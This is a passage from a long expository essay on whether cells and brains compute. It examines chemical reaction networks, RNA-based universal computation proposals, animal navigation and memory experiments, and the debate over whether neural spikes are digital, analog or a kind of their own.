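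y = ½(s + √(s² + 4g))

With g = 0.01, an input of 1 gives 1.01 and an input of −1 gives 0.01. The neuron passes on positive sums and reduces negative ones to almost zero, as the units of many electronic networks do.

The neurons' concentrations then control how fast other molecules form and decay, and the concentrations of those molecules feed back into the neurons. Dack and colleagues proved that, with enough neurons reacting fast enough, such a network can approximate any well-behaved system of equations as closely as one likes. They trained networks on an electronic computer to settle into one of several stable states, to oscillate, and to behave chaotically. In a follow-up, *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026) trained networks to change from one kind of behaviour to another as conditions change. These networks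 were simulated, although Dack and colleagues argue that they could be built using strand displacement.

Being able to approximate every system is weaker than universal computation. Each new target or higher accuracy requires a different network, often with more neurons, just as longer inputs require a larger logic circuit. Each network has a fixed number of concentrations, and if these stay within bounds and fluctuate slightly, then by Maass and Orponen's theorem the network is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

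One resemblance to real cells seems more than superficial. *Autonomous learning of generative models with chemical reaction network ensembles* (2025) gives a theoretical design for chemical systems that adjust themselves until they match the statistics of their surroundings. They do this through a form of integral feedback, in which a correction keeps accumulating as long as an error remains. The methyl groups on the receptors of *E. coli* work in the same way.

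### From the test tube to the cell

Since the late 1990s, engineers have also built logic gates from genes in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. A fairly large logic function uses six to eight genes, according to Goñi-Moreno (2024) in *Biocomputation*, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000. A few designs have memory, such as the toggle switch of 2000, which is a finite automaton with two states. Its two genes each make a protein that turns the other gene off, so whichever is on stays on. Adding one chemical disables the first protein, which lets the second gene take over, and adding another switches the first gene back on.

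Goñi-Moreno wants the field to go beyond what he calls conventional Turing computation, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet built a biological system that does. His best example of something cells could do better than computers is a soil bacterium that detects when two pollutants together endanger a plant and responds. This would be valuable, but the computation requires only one AND gate. The bacterium's advantage is that it lives in the soil, in contact with the chemicals.

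He also likens DNA to the tape of a Turing machine with many heads, because many enzymes move along it, let go and bind again elsewhere. But the heads he describes (RNA polymerase, helicases that open the DNA for copying, and proteins that control genes) do not change the DNA's letters, and universal computation needs a string that the cell rewrites.

A cell would have very little room to achieve universal computation by counting molecules instead. Soloveichik and colleagues note that *E. coli* makes fewer than a hundred copies of the protein from more than 80 percent of its genes, and a count that never goes above a hundred holds less than seven bits. Even if all of the cell's few million protein molecules were of one kind, the count would hold only about 21 or 22 bits. Cell division would also destroy an exact count, because the molecules split between the daughter cells more or less at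 random.

The theorems show that a suitable list of reactions or set of tiles can do everything a Turing machine does, so chemistry is not too messy for universal computation. But only particular lists of reactions are universal, and the ones above came from people who were trying to build a computer. Enough transistors like those in a doorbell, wired correctly, would make a universal computer, but the doorbell is not one. To show that a cell computes universally, a biologist would have to find such a list of reactions at work inside it, along with a memory that can grow. A string of RNA is a more promising place to look for that memory than a count of molecules.

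## Memory molecules in neurons and universal computation in RNA, from 2009

The idea that RNA might serve as a cell's working memory comes partly from research on animals. In 2009 the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* that animals need a kind of memory neuroscientists had not found, and suggested looking for it in molecules. In 2020 Akhlaghpour proposed that cells edit RNA in a way that amounts to universal computation.

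Gallistel and King's claim is mainly about organisation, specifically how brains store information, while Akhlaghpour's is about scope, meaning what RNA can compute. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, because a molecule can store a fact without being part of a universal computer.

### How an ant gets home

A desert ant wanders until it finds food and then walks more or less straight back to its nest, even without landmarks. Navigators call this dead reckoning. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, describes it as adding each new displacement to the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose an ant makes four legs:

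| Leg | Total east | Total north |
|---|---|---|
| 6 metres east | 6 | 0 |
| 5 metres north | 6 | 5 |
| 3 metres west | 3 | 5 |
| 1 metre south | 3 | 4 |

The nest is now 3 metres west and 4 metres south, or 5 metres away in a straight line. The ant can forget the separate legs of its trip, but it has to keep the two totals, and they must not shrink with time. Gallistel points out that if they did, the ant's brain would represent it as getting closer to home while it sat still.

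A look-up table would need a row for every possible outward path. If each step goes in one of four directions, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, paths of 20 steps, and every extra step makes the table four times as large. Running totals avoid this because many paths end in the same place, so those trillion paths have only 441 possible end points.

The argument is stronger for birds. A western scrub jay hides food in more than 30,000 places and fetches it weeks or months later. To fly from a cache at 3 east and 4 north to one at 10 east and 1 north, it can subtract the first position from the second and head 7 east and 3 south. With 30,000 caches there are about 900 million such trips (Gallistel's figure of 10^10 is about ten times too high), and no brain could have a separate circuit for each. One circuit for subtraction would be enough if the brain could fetch any two stored positions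 and feed them to it. Gallistel and King call this an addressable read-write memory, in which the brain stores a value, finds it later by some kind of address, and combines it with other values.

Jays also remember what they hid, when they hid it and which other jay was watching. They prefer mealworms to peanuts, but once they have learned that mealworms rot, they go to the peanuts first if the mealworms have been hidden too long. To do this, they must compare how long ago they hid the food with their memory of how long mealworms take to rot, which is hard to explain as one event triggering the memory of another.

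Some of Gallistel and King's supporters draw a bigger conclusion, such as Trettenbrein's (2016) claim in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* that even insect navigation requires the capabilities of a Turing machine. But a finite automaton is enough to track the position of an ant that never goes more than 1,000 steps from its nest, because the ant can be in only about two million places, which 21 bits can record. An ant with no limit on its range would need numbers that can grow, but it would still only be adding to them. The jay needs more storage, about 375 kilobytes if the place, time, contents and witness of each cache take 100 bits, but that is also a fixed amount.

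Gallistel infers that the memory must pack gigabytes into cubic microns, which would rule out synapses. But even solid DNA holds only about a quarter of a gigabyte per cubic micron, and nothing he describes a jay doing needs that density. At one bit per synapse, three million synapses would be enough for the jay's memories, and a bird's brain has many billions.

### Can a brain read a synapse?

Gallistel has two better objections to storing facts in synapses. First, a synapse's strength depends on several things at once, such as how often two cells fired together and how close in time, and these can't all be recovered from a single number. Second, the receiving neuron gets only the strength multiplied by the incoming signal, so a result of 6 could come from a signal of 2 and a strength of 3, or a signal of 3 and a strength of 2.

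Both points are correct about one synapse, but they are much weaker objections to a network, because the brain needs the stored fact, not the strength of any particular synapse. Suppose one landmark activates two input neurons as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), where the minus sign means that a neuron fires below its usual rate. The brain has to store a distance of 3 for the first landmark and 7 for the second.

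In this example, each synapse changes with each experience by half the product of the distance and its own input. The first landmark adds 1.5 to both synapses. The second adds 3.5 to one and takes 3.5 from the other, leaving them at 5 and −2. The output is then 5 − 2 = 3 when the first landmark reappears and 5 + 2 = 7 when the second does.

So neither synapse holds either distance, yet the network returns both correctly after one exposure to each. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) restates the critique as a claim that associations alone cannot capture numerical values, and this small network is a counterexample. Engineers call it a correlation matrix memory, after work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972, and Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021) discuss one alongside the scrub jay's caching in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*. But with two input neurons, the network can hold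 only two such pairs without errors, and storing more takes more neurons.

The Brains Blog's *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) argues that much of the book attacks a straw man, since most cognitive neuroscientists already believe that brains represent things, and that it is far from clear that known mechanisms are too weak. Mole's *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (2014) argues the second point in detail for the ant.

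Gallistel and King had concentrated on models that keep the running total by passing it round a loop of neurons. If the loop returns 99 percent of the signal on each pass and makes ten passes a second, only 37 percent is left after ten seconds. Mole replied with a network that Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues had published in 2008. It has 36 columns of 100 memory cells, one column for each 10 degrees of the compass. While the ant walks in some direction, an input neuron for that direction fires at a rate that depends on the ant's speed. Each firing has a 5 percent chance of switching on each cell in the column, and a cell that comes on stays on. The number of active cells in a column therefore records how far the ant has gone that way. A final layer compares the 36 counts and selects a direction. The whole network has 5,151 neurons. It was tested on the recorded paths of real ants and found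 the way back to within about 20 degrees, roughly as accurate as the ants themselves.

The count is only roughly proportional to distance, though Mole calls it proportional. After 10 firings about 40 of the 100 cells are on, and after 20 firings about 64, because many firings hit cells that are already active. The count therefore underestimates long legs of the journey. Mole admits a more serious problem: neurons are known to keep firing by themselves for tens of seconds at most, while an ant's journey lasts tens of minutes.

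Mole proposes sending the pattern round a loop after all. This works better than before because each memory cell is either on or off, so the loop can restore a weakened signal on every pass, as a digital circuit does. The ant's sum therefore doesn't require an undiscovered kind of memory, though nobody has shown that ants do it this way. Mole thinks Gallistel may well be right about more sophisticated abilities.

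### A universal system without a machine head

Akhlaghpour turned to RNA because a strand can get longer while the cell works on it, whereas the usual network models have a fixed memory. But a molecular Turing machine would need enzymes far more elaborate than the ribosome, and he finds it hard to imagine biologists overlooking one. He therefore uses combinatory logic, which, unlike a Turing machine, has no head or states. Moses Schönfinkel invented this system, and Haskell Curry later reinvented and developed it.

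In combinatory logic the program and its data form one string. The first letter acts on the terms that follow it, where a term is either one letter or a group in brackets. Four letters are enough for universal computation:

- F x y → y, which deletes a term
- C x y z → x z y, which swaps two terms
- W x y → x y y, which copies a term
- B x y z → x (y z), which puts two terms in brackets

In the string CFxy, the letter C acts on the three terms after it (F, x and y) and swaps the last two, which gives Fyx. F then deletes the y and leaves x.

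This shows that CF keeps the first of two terms and F keeps the second, so a program can use them as "true" and "false". The string p q F computes "p and q". If p is true, it keeps the first of the two terms after it, which is q, and if p is false, it keeps the second, which is F. With p true and q false, the string is CFFF, which becomes FFF and then F, the correct answer.

Strings can also run forever. In WWW, the first W copies the last, which produces WWW again. More complicated strings grow as they run, which gives the system the expandable memory a universal computer needs. Every Turing machine has an equivalent string, and the number of steps the string takes rises only in proportion to the number the machine takes.

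### Writing the letters in RNA

In Akhlaghpour's model, each letter is a short sequence of RNA and each rule has its own enzyme. The enzymes work at the end of the strand that cells most often lengthen and trim. The F enzyme needs only one cut, because the strand it cuts off contains everything that should disappear. The C enzyme makes three cuts and three joins. The model needs no central controller because the order in which the enzymes act does not change the final answer.

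Deleting a term is hardest when the term is a bracketed group, because the enzyme has to find where the group ends, and the group may contain other groups. No finite automaton can solve this bracket problem, so a single enzyme moving along a strand cannot either.

RNA can match brackets by folding. Let GGACU stand for an opening bracket and AGUCC for a closing one. Read backwards, the second sequence pairs with the first letter by letter. The strand therefore folds into a stem-loop, in which the paired brackets form the stem and everything between them forms the loop. An enzyme can treat the base of the stem as a single term and remove a group of any length with one cut.

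Folding is less reliable than this suggests. If all opening brackets shared one sequence and all closing brackets shared another, the string ()() could fold in two ways, because the middle two brackets could pair with each other and so could the outer two. Short loops tend to form first, which favors the intended pairing, and different pairs of brackets could use different sequences. Akhlaghpour accepts that folding is a serious challenge. An estimated 20 to 50 percent of messenger RNAs take more than one shape, and cutting a strand can change how the rest of it folds. He suggests that proteins might hold the right stems in place.

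Two of the four rules are also hard to carry out. Copying a group requires making new RNA from RNA, and humans and fruit flies have no dedicated enzyme for that. The bracket rule requires inserting a new stem. Akhlaghpour's last model avoids both problems by using a system of addresses and only the letters B, C and K, where K keeps the first of two terms.

Each strand in this model has a sequence at one end as its address, and another strand can refer to it by carrying the matching sequence. The two pair up, and a cut and two joins insert the first strand into the second. A program that repeats contains a reference to its own address, and each repetition uses up one copy of the program. Ordinary transcription keeps making fresh copies from a gene, so stems only have to move from one place to another.

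To show that this works, Akhlaghpour wrote a program that adds two whole numbers of any size. It uses one strand of 2,518 letters and another of 202. Adding 6 and 2 takes at least four copies of the long strand and five of the short one, and produces a strand with the binary digits 1000, which is 8. In his computer simulation, the number of operations grew with the number of digits, as it does when people add on paper.

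### What cells are known to do

The table compares what Akhlaghpour's models need with what cells are known to do.

| The models need | What biologists have observed | What is hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a term | Cells routinely splice pieces out of RNA | An enzyme that removes exactly one term beside a given motif |
| Swapping two terms | Some RNAs contain their gene's pieces in a changed order | An enzyme that makes the swap wherever it finds a motif |
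| Matching brackets | RNA folds into stem-loops inside other stem-loops | Enzymes that treat a stem as a bracket |
| Adding brackets | Cells contain loose double-stranded RNA | Its insertion into another strand |
| Copying a term | Cells' RNA polymerase copies the RNA of some viruses | Copying a chosen stretch of the cell's own RNA |
| A code | Ribosomes read triplets as amino acids | Any motif that stands for F, C, B, W or K |

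The observations make the chemistry plausible. But cells also cut and join RNA for ordinary gene expression, so these reactions are weak evidence that cells contain a universal computer. Only finding the code would show that, and there is no evidence for it.

Akhlaghpour also argues that universal computation is so easy to reach, and so useful, that evolution would probably have found it. He adds that less than 2 percent of the human genome ends up in finished messenger RNA, while cells transcribe most of the rest, and he proposes that the rest holds the programs and data. Some biologists think most of this DNA has no function, and they point to the onion, which has about five times as much DNA as a human and no obvious need for it.

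Speed is another problem for the theory. RNA polymerase writes 36 to 200 bits a second, while human speech carries roughly 40. Editing is far slower. The spliceosome, the machine that splices RNA, takes about 30 seconds to make two cuts and one join. Akhlaghpour's addition program needs about 10,000 cuts and joins, so a single sum would take 28 hours if they happened one at a time at that speed. Half of a cell's RNA molecules break down in about seven hours. Some of the edits could happen at the same time, and he never meant the program to resemble what cells do. Still, this method would be too slow for an ant that must keep updating its totals to find its way home. The theory looks more plausible for slow processes, such as an embryo's development.

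A jay's memories would also outlast the RNA. About one strand in 17 million would be left after a week. Akhlaghpour suggests that neurons copy the results into their DNA, which can last a lifetime. A 2018 report that healthy human neurons rearrange a gene in this way is disputed.

### How to look for it

The theory predicts RNA strands that differ systematically from the genes they came from, and some should be longer. Laboratories might already have the data to test this. Software that analyses RNA sequences usually discards those that don't match the genome, and Akhlaghpour proposes searching the discarded ones for rare edits that recur beside the same motifs. There is good reason to discard them, though, because mismatches can be technical errors. When a group reported widespread differences between human RNA and DNA in 2011, several critics attributed most of them to such errors.

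Once biologists had a candidate motif, they could test it more directly by making a strand with that motif followed by two known terms, putting it into a cell and seeing whether the terms change places. They could then replace the terms with longer groups. An enzyme that follows the C rule would swap groups of any length, while one that only rearranges a particular gene would not. To show that such a system matters, they would have to change a strand's sequence and correctly predict the effect on the animal.

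Akhlaghpour says that the theory would be false if most non-coding DNA turned out to be unnecessary, or if random sequences could replace it without completely disrupting development, cognition and cell function. In 2004 Marcelo Nóbrega, Edward Rubin and colleagues removed two stretches totalling about 2.3 million letters from the mouse genome, and the mice seemed normal. The removed DNA was less than a thousandth of the genome, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

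### Automata that join and cut

Svahn and Prokopenko (2020), in *An Ansatz for computational undecidability in RNA automata*, also allowed only joining and cutting, but reached universality by building the standard machines of computer science one level at a time.

Their finite automaton keeps its state in one RNA strand. To check that every a in a sequence is followed by at least one b, it uses one enzyme to join a piece to the strand when an a arrives and another to cut the piece off when a b arrives. A second a in a row adds another piece, which puts the strand into a state that means "reject". The machine accepts the input bab because the strand ends as it started, and rejects aba because a piece is still attached.

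The next machine uses a second strand as a stack, joining symbols to its end and cutting them off again. With two stacks, the machine can compute anything a Turing machine can.

The universal version uses three strands and simulates a 2-tag system, a simple kind of rewriting that reads the first symbol of a word, deletes the first two, and adds symbols to the end that depend on the one it read. If the rule for a is to add cc, then acb becomes bcc. Each rule begins with the complement of the symbol it applies to, so base pairing matches the symbol to the right rule.

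The two proposals differ most in how much order they need. Svahn and Prokopenko's design needs symbols to arrive one at a time, each reaction to finish before the next begins, no reaction to run backwards, and an enzyme to exist for every cut and join. They call this a "perfect world", and a real cell is nothing like it. Akhlaghpour's enzymes can act in any order and at several places at once, which is a considerable advantage for guessing what a cell might contain, though his model needs reliable folding and address-matching. Neither group has built its system, but both designs are closer to nature than most DNA machines made in laboratories.

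In Svahn and Prokopenko's hypothesis about evolution, a universal RNA machine could read its own description and reach a question it cannot decide. They suggest that the environment then acts as what Turing called an oracle, an outside source of answers that no machine can compute, and that life produces novelty by settling such questions.

This goes well beyond their construction. The environment can end a computation that would otherwise run for ever, for instance by killing the cell, but this does not solve the halting problem any more than switching off a frozen laptop does. To be an oracle, the environment would have to give the correct answer every time, and they offer no reason to think that it does.

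### Memories inside single cells

The best evidence that a cell can store a number comes from the cerebellum. If a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone after the same delay, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The learned blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons that fire steadily but pause at the right time.

In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues replaced the tone and the puff with direct stimulation in ferrets. They stimulated the fibres leading directly to a Purkinje cell and then, after a fixed delay of between 150 and 300 milliseconds, the separate fibre that normally signals the puff. After training, the cell paused at about the right time for that delay. The incoming signal contained no timing information, and blocking the neighbouring inhibitory neurons did not remove the effect. Trettenbrein quotes their conclusion that the mechanism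 is "cellular rather than a network property".

This is a real problem for the idea that learning only makes connections stronger or weaker, because a synapse's strength does not by itself specify when to respond. But the finding does not show that RNA stores the interval. Gallistel (2017) says in *The Coding Question* that nobody knows what physical change encodes such an interval. The memory is also very small. Telling apart ten possible delays takes less than four bits, which a protein with a few sites for chemical marks could hold.

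In the 1960s several researchers claimed to have transferred memories between animals by moving RNA, but the field dropped the idea in the 1970s. In 2018 Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues revived it using *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. They gave slugs electric shocks to the tail, which makes the animals pull in their siphons for much longer when touched. They then injected RNA from the nervous systems of shocked slugs into seven slugs that had never been shocked. Those slugs pulled in their siphons for about 40 seconds when touched, while slugs given RNA from unshocked donors did not show the long response. A drug that stops cells from attaching methyl groups to DNA blocked the effect.

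The RNA clearly had an effect in this experiment, but being easily startled is a single quantity that can go up or down, and a hormone could transfer it too. So the experiment doesn't show that the RNA carried a description of anything.

People remember more from several short study sessions than from one long one, and Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues found in 2024 that cells from outside the brain can show a similar effect. They engineered two human cell lines, one of them from kidney tissue, to make a glowing protein whenever a gene switch involved in memory came on. Four three-minute pulses of a chemical, spaced ten minutes apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one twelve-minute pulse. The response therefore depends on the pattern of the pulses as well as their total length, and it does not require synapses. A finite automaton could also respond this way,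 as could the methyl groups of *E. coli*.

In 2025 Davide Coda, Johannes Gräff and colleagues showed that chemical marks on one gene, *Arc*, can control a memory in mice. *Arc* is active in neurons that take part in learning. The researchers changed the marks on its control region only in the neurons that had been active while the mice learned to fear a place. The memory weakened when the marks shut the gene down and strengthened when they opened it. Undoing the change reversed the effect. The marks act as a molecular switch in the cell nucleus, but the protein that *Arc* encodes acts largely on synapses, the connections between neurons. The result therefore fits a theory in which a memory's content is stored in these connections and the nucleus controls them.

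### The case for synapses

Trettenbrein cites three more findings against the idea that synapses store memories. In 2014 Shanping Chen, Glanzman and colleagues grew *Aplysia* neurons in a dish, used a kind of training to make them form new synapses, and then eliminated those synapses with drugs. The memory could still come back. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a place and gave them a drug that prevents cells from making the proteins that strengthen synapses. The mice seemed to have forgotten, yet they froze in fear when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training. The third finding is that the tiny spines on which most excitatory synapses sit keep disappearing and reappearing, even in animals that are learning nothing.

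Each of these points has a reply. Ryan and Tonegawa's group found that the neurons involved were still connected to each other in the forgetful mice. They proposed that the memory lies in which cells connect, with synapse strength needed mainly to retrieve it, which is still a network theory. Trettenbrein cites two 2009 studies on the turnover of spines, but Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan, who wrote one of them, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They found that most new spines vanished, but a small fraction lasted, as did most of the spines that had formed early in life. They thought this was enough to support lifelong memories.

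The proteins in a lasting synapse still wear out, as Rosen's enzymes do. A 2024 study by Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor and colleagues suggests how the synapse can stay strong anyway. The protein KIBRA holds the enzyme PKMζ at strengthened synapses, and the enzyme keeps them strong. Individual molecules are replaced, but the pairing continues. Drugs that separated the two proteins erased a month-old memory in mice without measurably affecting ordinary signalling between neurons.

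Other experiments have changed synapses directly and observed the effect on behaviour. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues trained rats to fear the stimulation of one bundle of fibres. A pattern of light pulses known to weaken synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern known to strengthen them restored it. In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues made a light-sensitive protein that gathers in spines that have recently grown. After mice learned to balance on a turning rod, light that shrank those spines removed the skill. Shrinking spines that had grown while the mice learned a different task left it intact.

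The simplest version of the synaptic theory, in which neurons that fire together wire together, also has problems. In 2025 Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, about a week after the mice had learned something. The neurons that had been active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. They had formed more junctions in which one nerve ending contacts several partners, whether or not those partners had been active. So learning does change the wiring, but nobody can yet tell from the changes what the mice learned.

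Hayashi-Takagi's experiment used spines from a different task as a control, and the RNA experiments have no equivalent. That control showed that the change was specific to one skill, whereas the 2018 slug experiment showed only that the recipients became more reactive. A comparable test of memory molecules would train two groups of animals to respond after different delays, such as 150 and 300 milliseconds, and inject RNA from each group into untrained animals. If the recipients responded at their donors' delays, the RNA would have to carry the length of the delay.

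## Whether neural signals are digital, analog or a third kind, from 2013

Neurons send most of their messages to one another as spikes. McCulloch and Pitts treated each spike as a logical "yes" and concluded that the brain is digital, and other theorists soon answered that it is analog. In 2013 the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but "sui generis", meaning a kind of its own.

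This claim is about how brains are organised. Piccinini and Bahar accept that brains compute, and an unfamiliar kind of signal would not by itself let a brain solve new problems.

### Five steps to a third kind

Their argument runs like this:

1. Digital computation processes strings of digits.
2. Analog computation processes continuous signals.
3. Neurons typically process spike trains, and what matters about a spike train is how often the spikes come or exactly when they come.
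4. A spike train is not a string of digits.
5. A spike train is not a continuous signal either, because it consists of separate spikes that either happen or don't.

Most of the definitions come from an earlier paper, Piccinini and Scarantino's *Computation vs. Information Processing*. It defines a digit as any state that the system can reliably and unambiguously tell apart from the others, whether or not it stands for a number, so the letters of DNA are digits to a polymerase. Digital processing doesn't have to follow a stored program, so a net of logic gates counts as digital, as do most artificial neural networks. The claim that brains are not digital is therefore much stronger than the claim that they don't run software. An analog computer, such as the differential analyser, works on continuous quantities.

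The argument also needs a definition of computation broad enough to include something that is neither digital nor analog. Otherwise step 5 might only show that brains don't compute. Piccinini and Scarantino call a process a computation in the generic sense if its function is to manipulate signals by a rule that depends only on differences along some dimension of the signals, such as height, number or timing, and not on what the signals are made of. For example, the same rule can be used to add beads, pencil marks or voltages. Digestion is not a computation in this sense, because its rule applies to starch and protein, and a stomach can't digest pebbles of the same size.

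If only the rate and timing of spikes matter, a rule for spikes could also run on pulses in silicon, and brains compute in the generic sense. Piccinini and Scarantino say that this follows "by definition". The only uncertain step is the assumption that the rest of the chemistry doesn't matter.

### Does the chemistry matter?

*Situated Neural Representations* gives a reason to think it doesn't. A nervous system has to combine light, sound and pressure to control one body, so it converts them all into a common kind of signal. Cochlear implants support this. They bypass the damaged sensory cells of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve with electrodes, and many deaf people learn to understand speech from the resulting spikes.

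Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, argues that most signalling in the brain, spikes included, depends on its medium. In chemical transmission, for example, the same spike excites the next cell if the fibre releases glutamate, usually inhibits it if the fibre releases GABA, and may change its responses for minutes if the fibre releases dopamine. Defenders of the broad definition can reply that a model represents each of these effects by a number, and that every computer part needs a medium it can read (a transistor cannot read pencil marks). This reply works well for fast excitation and inhibition, but less well for slow chemical signals that also alter a cell's growth and energy supply, because there signal processing and cell upkeep may be one process.

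In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, the philosopher Corey Maley distinguishes two readings of the medium-independence condition and argues that the account fails on both, in one case because too many things turn out to compute. The account's definition is broad. *Biological computation* uses a similar one and treats the heart as a biological computer. Its other example is the Venus flytrap, which snaps shut if something touches its hairs twice within about 20 seconds. The plant remembers one touch and applies a rule about the next, as a small finite automaton does. Calling this computation isn't absurd, but a definition that covers flytraps explains very little about thought, so "the brain computes" is a modest claim in this sense.

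### Looking for digits in a spike train

The obvious way to turn spikes into digits is to cut time into slices and write 1 for a slice with a spike and 0 for a slice without. Suppose a neuron fires at 12, 19 and 31 milliseconds. Over the first 40 milliseconds, slices of 10 milliseconds give 0101. If the slices start at 5 milliseconds instead, the same spikes give 111. Slices of 5 milliseconds starting at zero give 00110010. Voltages in a chip also vary continuously, but its parts read them only when a clock ticks, and nobody has found a clock that all neurons share.

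*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) explains that engineers decide how a machine's physical states translate into symbols before they switch it on, but no one did this for natural systems, and the same system can carry out different computations under different translations. For spikes, the receiving neuron narrows the choice of translation, since it responds to some differences in the spikes and ignores others.

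Take a simplified neuron that fires when its voltage has risen by 10 millivolts. Each incoming spike adds 6 millivolts, which then leak away, falling to 37 percent of their value after 10 milliseconds. When a second spike arrives t milliseconds after the first, the voltage reaches

6 + 6e^(−t/10)

This is at least 10, and the neuron fires, if t is about 4 milliseconds or less. If time is divided into 5-millisecond slices, spikes at 4 and 6 milliseconds fall into different slices but make the neuron fire, while spikes at 0 and 4.5 milliseconds share a slice but don't. The slices are useful for analysing the data, but whether the neuron fires depends on the interval between the spikes. The intervals don't divide cleanly into two types either, because for any interval between 3 and 5 milliseconds, a stray half a millivolt is enough to change the outcome.

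Thinner slices would lose less information. With slices of a thousandth of a second, one can write almost any spike train as a string of 0s and 1s. But having a digital description doesn't make a signal digital, because any signal of limited precision has one, including the sound of a violin.

Very small shifts in spike timing matter to some animals. In 2017 Kyle Srivastava, Samuel Sober and colleagues studied the muscles that Bengalese finches use to breathe. Patterns with the same number of spikes went with different air pressures, depending on millisecond-scale differences in timing. When the researchers stimulated the muscle with patterns that differed only in timing, the pressure changed. A digital reading with coarse time slices would have missed timing differences that the bird uses.

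The brain's own rhythms are the best candidate for a clock inside it. In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that short-term memory stores one item in each cycle of a fast rhythm, about 25 milliseconds long, nested inside a slower one. A slow cycle of 170 milliseconds would hold about seven items in a fixed order, much like a string. The nested rhythms exist, but it is unclear how sharply the receiving cells separate one fast cycle from the next. Piccinini (2021), in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, allows that some neural signals may be digital or nearly so, and calls this an open empirical question.

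Activity in groups of neurons resembles digits more than single spike trains do. In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and colleagues trained mice to remember briefly whether to lick left or right, and used light to disturb activity in the frontal cortex while the mice waited. Afterwards the activity moved back to one of two end points. If it moved to the wrong one, the mouse tended to lick the wrong way. A digital chip similarly pushes its voltages back to one of two levels. One remembered bit is not a string, and nobody has shown that the cortex reads such states in order by a rule. But step 4 of the argument is about spike trains, so it could be true even if groups of neurons hold something very like digits.

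Piccinini describes the received view as holding that cognition is a kind of digital computation over representations. Theories of this sort explain reasoning by rules that rewrite strings of symbols, much as a program does. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that theories which rely on non-neural notions of computation need to be replaced or reinterpreted. Reinterpretation seems more likely. A chip runs programs even though its voltages are continuous, so a discovery about spikes can't refute a theory about symbols. But supporters of such a theory still have to explain which brain states are the symbols, what keeps them distinct, and how the brain reads them in order.

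### A clock whose hand jumps

Maley rejects step 2. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, points out that some historical analog computers worked in discrete steps, so continuity can't be what makes a computer analog. On Maley's account, a signal is analog if its size increases (or decreases) with whatever it represents, whether smoothly or in jumps. Maley's example in *Structural and Analog Representation* is a thermometer whose liquid rises as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer instead replaces one pattern of symbols with another.

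A receptor that fires faster when pressure increases is analog by this test, although its spikes are separate events. Going from 29 to 30 spikes a second is a small increase, like the rise of a thermometer's liquid column from 29 to 30 degrees, whereas a digital display replaces both digits to show the same change.

| Signal | Continuous? | Larger when the thing represented is larger? |
|---|---|---|
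| Height of the liquid in a thermometer | yes | yes |
| Second hand that jumps once a second | no | yes |
| Firing rate of a pressure receptor | no | yes |
| Which place cell is firing | no | no |
| Digital thermometer | no | no |

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is at a particular spot. When the animal moves on, a different cell fires, and neighbouring cells don't even represent neighbouring spots. The animal's position is therefore encoded by which cell fires, not by a magnitude that rises or falls with position. Each cell does fire faster as the animal gets closer to its spot, so a defender of Maley could call that analog. But the position is represented across a population of cells, unlike the temperature in his thermometer. His definition makes much of neural signalling analog again, but I doubt it covers all of it.

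Piccinini writes that he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given how Maley defines analog computation, so they differ mostly over the word "analog" and not over how neurons work. They do disagree about representation, which is part of Maley's definition of analog, while Piccinini holds that a process can compute without representing anything. *Toward Analog Neural Computation* argues that spikes are not digital for the same reasons Piccinini and Bahar give, and keeps the claim that brains literally compute by classifying them as analog.

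### What a neuron does before it fires

Both definitions focus on the signals neurons send, but much of the processing happens earlier, in the dendrites, the branching fibres where most incoming synapses sit. Signals there are largely graded voltages that spread, add up and fade, so they are continuous by any definition. The standard model long treated dendrites as wires that deliver inputs to a single sum.

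In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of human neurons, in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They found a type of dendritic calcium spike that was largest when the input just reached the threshold and became smaller as the input grew. Suppose inputs A and B each contribute 1 unit, the threshold is 1, and the dendritic spike has size 1 for an input of 1 but 0.3 for an input of 2. If the cell body responds only to spikes larger than 0.5, the neuron responds to A or B alone but not to both together.

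This function is XOR, which no single threshold unit can compute. It comes from a response that peaks at an intermediate input, as in Conrad and Zauner's pig enzyme. Gidon and colleagues observed the dendritic spike but demonstrated the XOR only in a computer model of the neuron, so the idea that a living brain uses the spike this way is a conjecture. The spike is also hard to classify as digital or analog, because it has a threshold like a digital signal and a graded size like an analog one.

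David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked in 2021 how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a neuron from the rat cortex and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers for a good match, for example seven layers of 128 units. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors pass more current when the nearby membrane is already excited, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch have a larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell.

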